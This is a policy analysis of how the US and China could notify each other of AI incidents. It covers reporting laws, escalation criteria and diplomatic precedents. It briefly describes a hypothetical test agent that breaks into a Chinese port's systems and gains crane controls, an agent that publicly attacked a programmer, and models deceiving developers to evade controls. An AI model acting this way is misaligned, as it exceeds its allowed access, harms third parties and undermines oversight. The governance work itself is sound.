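Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. Without such rules, a government may have a working channel to its rival but no information about the incident to share.

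The United States still has no clear federal duty to report AI incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports to Washington but does not have to. That office has no role in foreign relations, so a report about a Chinese server could sit there for some time before anyone thought to tell Beijing.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while California allows 15 days. But the Chinese rule is meant for ordinary incidents on an operator's own network, and it may not cover a Chinese developer whose agent has damaged someone else's network abroad.

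Most other countries are no better prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, assesses 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment would miss secret arrangements, but a reporting duty has to be public for companies to obey it, so secrecy probably does not explain much of the gap.

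### Deciding which incidents to pass on

The threshold for notifying the other side has to be low enough that it doesn't have to discover a break-in by itself, but high enough that officials aren't flooded with trivial notices. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set it in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They reduced 27 considerations from AI law, incident databases and fields such as health and finance to eight criteria. Officials would go through the criteria in order, then escalate the incident (mobilize other countries), send an alert offering information or help, or take no international action.

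Gomez and colleagues left out whether anybody intended the harm, because officials seldom know this at the start. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The same approach makes sense for AI, since a government could send a warning without first settling who was to blame.

An invented case shows how the criteria work. An American developer is testing an agent that researches freight prices. The agent breaks into the scheduling system of a Chinese port and rearranges the cranes' timetable, which stops loading for nine hours. It also gains access to the controls of a crane with people working underneath, but does not move it. The developer then shuts the agent down and confirms that no copy is still running.

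| Criterion | Answer in the port case |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes. The transcript shows the agent changing the timetable |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes. The framework excludes no field |
| 3. Has an AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have the weights of a dangerous model been stolen, or has the developer lost control? | No. A yes would mean escalating at once |
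| 4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? | No earlier incident with the same cause has come to light |
| 5. Has harm of a recognized type reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | No. The disruption and financial loss are about level 3 |
| 6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it still spreading in a way that needs foreign help or cannot be reversed? | No. Only the port suffered, and the harm has stopped |
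| 7. Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | No. The port cannot get the nine hours back, but the effects abroad are small |
| 8. Was there a near miss that other AI systems could repeat? | Yes. Moving the crane could have killed people |

The result is an alert. If officials had assessed the case while the agent was still inside the port's system, they would have escalated at the sixth criterion, because the harm was continuing and only a company in another country could stop it. They would also have escalated at the third criterion if the developer had been unable to confirm that it could shut the agent down.

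A related incident could also change the result. If the same model had disrupted a port in Singapore three weeks earlier, officials would assess both as one incident with harm in two countries, which should be enough to escalate. Officials can combine incidents that occur within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 days if different models behave the same way. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins began 22 days apart, inside all three limits. But OpenAI did not find the first until August, so nobody could have connected them in July.

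The port case also shows a weakness in using the criteria between rivals. The sixth criterion counts the countries where harm happened, and the agent's origin matters only if officials need help stopping it. That works for containment, but afterwards Chinese officials would want to know why American software had been rearranging their cranes, and some would suspect sabotage. An alert would inform them but would not treat the case as urgent. Triolo's simpler trigger seems better for the United States and China, because unauthorised entry into the other country's systems would be enough by itself. It would produce more notices, but probably not an unmanageable number for now, since OpenAI's long review of past agent activity led it to warn dozens of institutions worldwide.

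### How the criteria did on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of each.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude; sexualized images of real people made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted for AI models to learn from |
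| Alert | An exposed database of AI agents' accounts; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| No action | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; a school shooting in Canada by a user whose account OpenAI had closed without telling the police |

The criteria worked best on single, severe events in which AI had an obvious role, and less well on harm that builds up from many small cases. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, but neither this case nor the chatbot case reached level 4 in any category. The severity scale has no good measure of distress or humiliation and does not adjust for child victims. Both cases escalated mainly because the harm crossed borders.

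Chatbots also cause some harm all the time, so the sixth criterion would keep chatbot cases escalated permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments agree on a normal level of harm and react to sudden increases, as financial regulators do with fraud.

The framework excludes no field, but the Israeli case, probably the most severe of the ten, ended in no action because the systems were military. Such an exclusion would leave out the malfunctioning military system that Ruhl worries about.

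The test is useful but limited. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. The team finished in April 2026, before the summer's break-ins, and none of its ten cases involved an agent that strayed from a developer's own test into a foreign government's computers.

### Gaps in the European and Californian rules

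Gomez and colleagues also compared the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 with their criteria. Both laws mostly require a developer to report only after harm has occurred. In the EU, that harm must be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California requires a report without harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. But the theft of a model's weights counts there only if it leads to something like death or injury.

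The developer may never find out about such harm. It can see that somebody has copied the weights, and a hospital abroad can see that its computers have failed, but neither can connect the two events. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working out who can see what at each stage of an incident and setting the trigger where somebody has the necessary data. Health officials already have triggers like this. A government must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting to see how far it spreads.

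Neither law makes companies add up related incidents. European banks, by contrast, must add up computer failures that happen within six months and share a cause, and report them if the total is serious enough. Neither law has a separate duty to report near misses, so the port's developer might not have to tell anyone about the crane.

The wording of reporting rules can also be a problem. An engineer who has to report within days may be unable to tell whether an agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues want regulators to translate such phrases into measurable signs in advance and test those signs on real cases.

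These gaps affect diplomacy because a government can only pass on information it has received. Developers are the first to see most accidents and have the least reason to report them voluntarily.

### Agreements drafted in advance

Governments may be more willing to close such gaps after a disaster, but a disaster does not guarantee good rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), compares the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. It concludes that the financial response succeeded because the crisis hurt all the major economies, officials understood its causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few of those institutions had the authority to act quickly. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but governments disputed its origin, politicized expert advice and had given the World Health Organization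 little power.

Three cases are too few to show which of the four conditions mattered most, but the one about shared harm is worrying for AI accidents. An accident caused by an American AI agent in a Chinese ministry would hurt China and embarrass the United States, which would make blame more attractive than cooperation. The two governments would find it easier to discuss if Chinese agents had recently caused a similar accident in the United States.

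Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before a crisis, when governments can discuss the wording without committing themselves. Each draft should fix the agreement's scope, main obligations and means of enforcement. Other parts should be interchangeable so negotiators can fit them to the crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line" could activate particular procedures. International organizations could also prepare their own procedures, which need no new treaty.

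Their example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, is weak evidence about crises. In it, governments agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. A draft had been ready for years, but no sudden disaster prompted the amendment, and governments took about seven years from the first proposals to adopt it.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires a state to tell others promptly about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across their borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in January 1985. Fear of another accident made governments willing to sign, and having the guidelines to build on helped them do so before the fear faded.

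A draft agreement on AI incidents could start with a standard notice. If an AI agent has broken into computer systems, the notice might state when the break-in happened, which systems the agent entered, whether it has stopped, which records the developer has saved and whom to call. Governments could agree on this form without settling who pays for the damage or whether anyone was careless.

Joint attribution also needs preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes, intelligence agencies and independent experts to establish contact before an incident so they can quickly agree on a basic account of what happened. They cite Britain and the European Union's condemnation of Russian hacking in May 2024 as a strong political signal. They also want the institutes to form rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence. This plan is realistic, but it would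 help least in the most dangerous cases, since China was not among the founding members of the institutes' international network.

### The UN's contact list and permanent forum

The UN, which includes both China and the United States, has run a directory of contacts for cyber incidents since May 2024. Each participating government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist. More than 100 governments had joined by mid-2025. UN staff regularly send test messages to check that the details still work, a modest but useful precaution because people change jobs.

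Somebody handling a stray AI agent could use the directory, since a break-in by an AI agent is still a cyber incident. But joining is voluntary, and a listed contact has no duty to answer. The directory also does not help the contact's government find out what a private developer knows.

In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary working groups on cybersecurity with a permanent forum. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it has now taken over, giving all member states a regular place to discuss how governments should behave in cyberspace. The forum does not investigate incidents or decide who caused them, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider such forums too slow for an emergency because members work by consensus. It could still be a good place to agree on a standard notice.

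### When the other side does not answer

This preparation could be wasted if the other government refuses to talk. A well-known recent example began on 28 January 2023, when a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. On 2 February, the US government announced that it was tracking the balloon over the country. The next day, China expressed regret and said it was a civilian research balloon that had blown off course. American officials said it was for spying.

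An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had broken with international practice by using force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China's refusal to talk after the balloon was shot down is a serious objection to relying on diplomacy in the aftermath of an AI incident. The acute phase was over, and the two governments had time to talk. China refused because it was angry, and it would probably be angry after an AI incident too. Calls to China had also gone unanswered before. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung in an empty room for hours.

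But the two governments were still talking through diplomats. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke by phone with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, the day before the shootdown, and they met in Munich two weeks after it. Military contact took much longer to recover. The American defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister did not speak again until April 2024, five months after the two presidents had agreed to restore military contacts. No further clash followed from the refusal, so it is hard to say what harm it did.

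Useful talks can also follow a refusal in the first hours. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. The American crew landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained them. About 12 hours passed before a senior Chinese official met the American ambassador. China released all 24 crew members eleven days after the collision, in return for a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Contact between the governments clearly caused the crew's release, because China was holding them and wanted an apology.

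The balloon case also shows the value of early notice. If the balloon had really drifted off course, China could have warned the United States before it crossed the border. Instead, China admitted ownership only after the Americans had gone public, as a government caught spying would also have done, so its explanation convinced almost nobody. A developer's home state would face the same problem if it admitted an agent's break-in only after the victim had discovered it.

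### Political and technical channels

Ministers refuse calls partly because answering is a public act. Taking Austin's call could have made Wei look weak days after the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon. But a specialist who is sent a list of compromised servers can read it without conceding anything, and the public seldom hears about it.

Political disputes can still interrupt technical contact, however, because a government can punish another by stopping almost any meeting. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended cooperation on legal assistance, drugs and other cross-border crime, which is mostly work for police and prosecutors.

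Routine notices have a better record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, it said it would continue to give these warnings. It had a strong reason to, because an unexplained launch might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The notices also don't require a conversation, since the other side only has to read them.

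An AI incident channel could work like the channels governments use to notify each other of missile launches. Specialists would send a standard notice as soon as a developer reported that its agent had entered the other country's systems, and the recipient could check the listed servers without replying. Such a channel would be more likely to keep working during a dispute than a line between ministers. However, a government knows about its own missile launches in advance, whereas it would learn of a company's stray agent only if the company reported it.

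Specialists cannot call off a reprisal, offer compensation or promise new laws, and a suspicious government may want to hear from somebody who can. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The specialist and political channels therefore need to be linked, so that a specialist who reads an alarming notice at night knows which minister's office to call.
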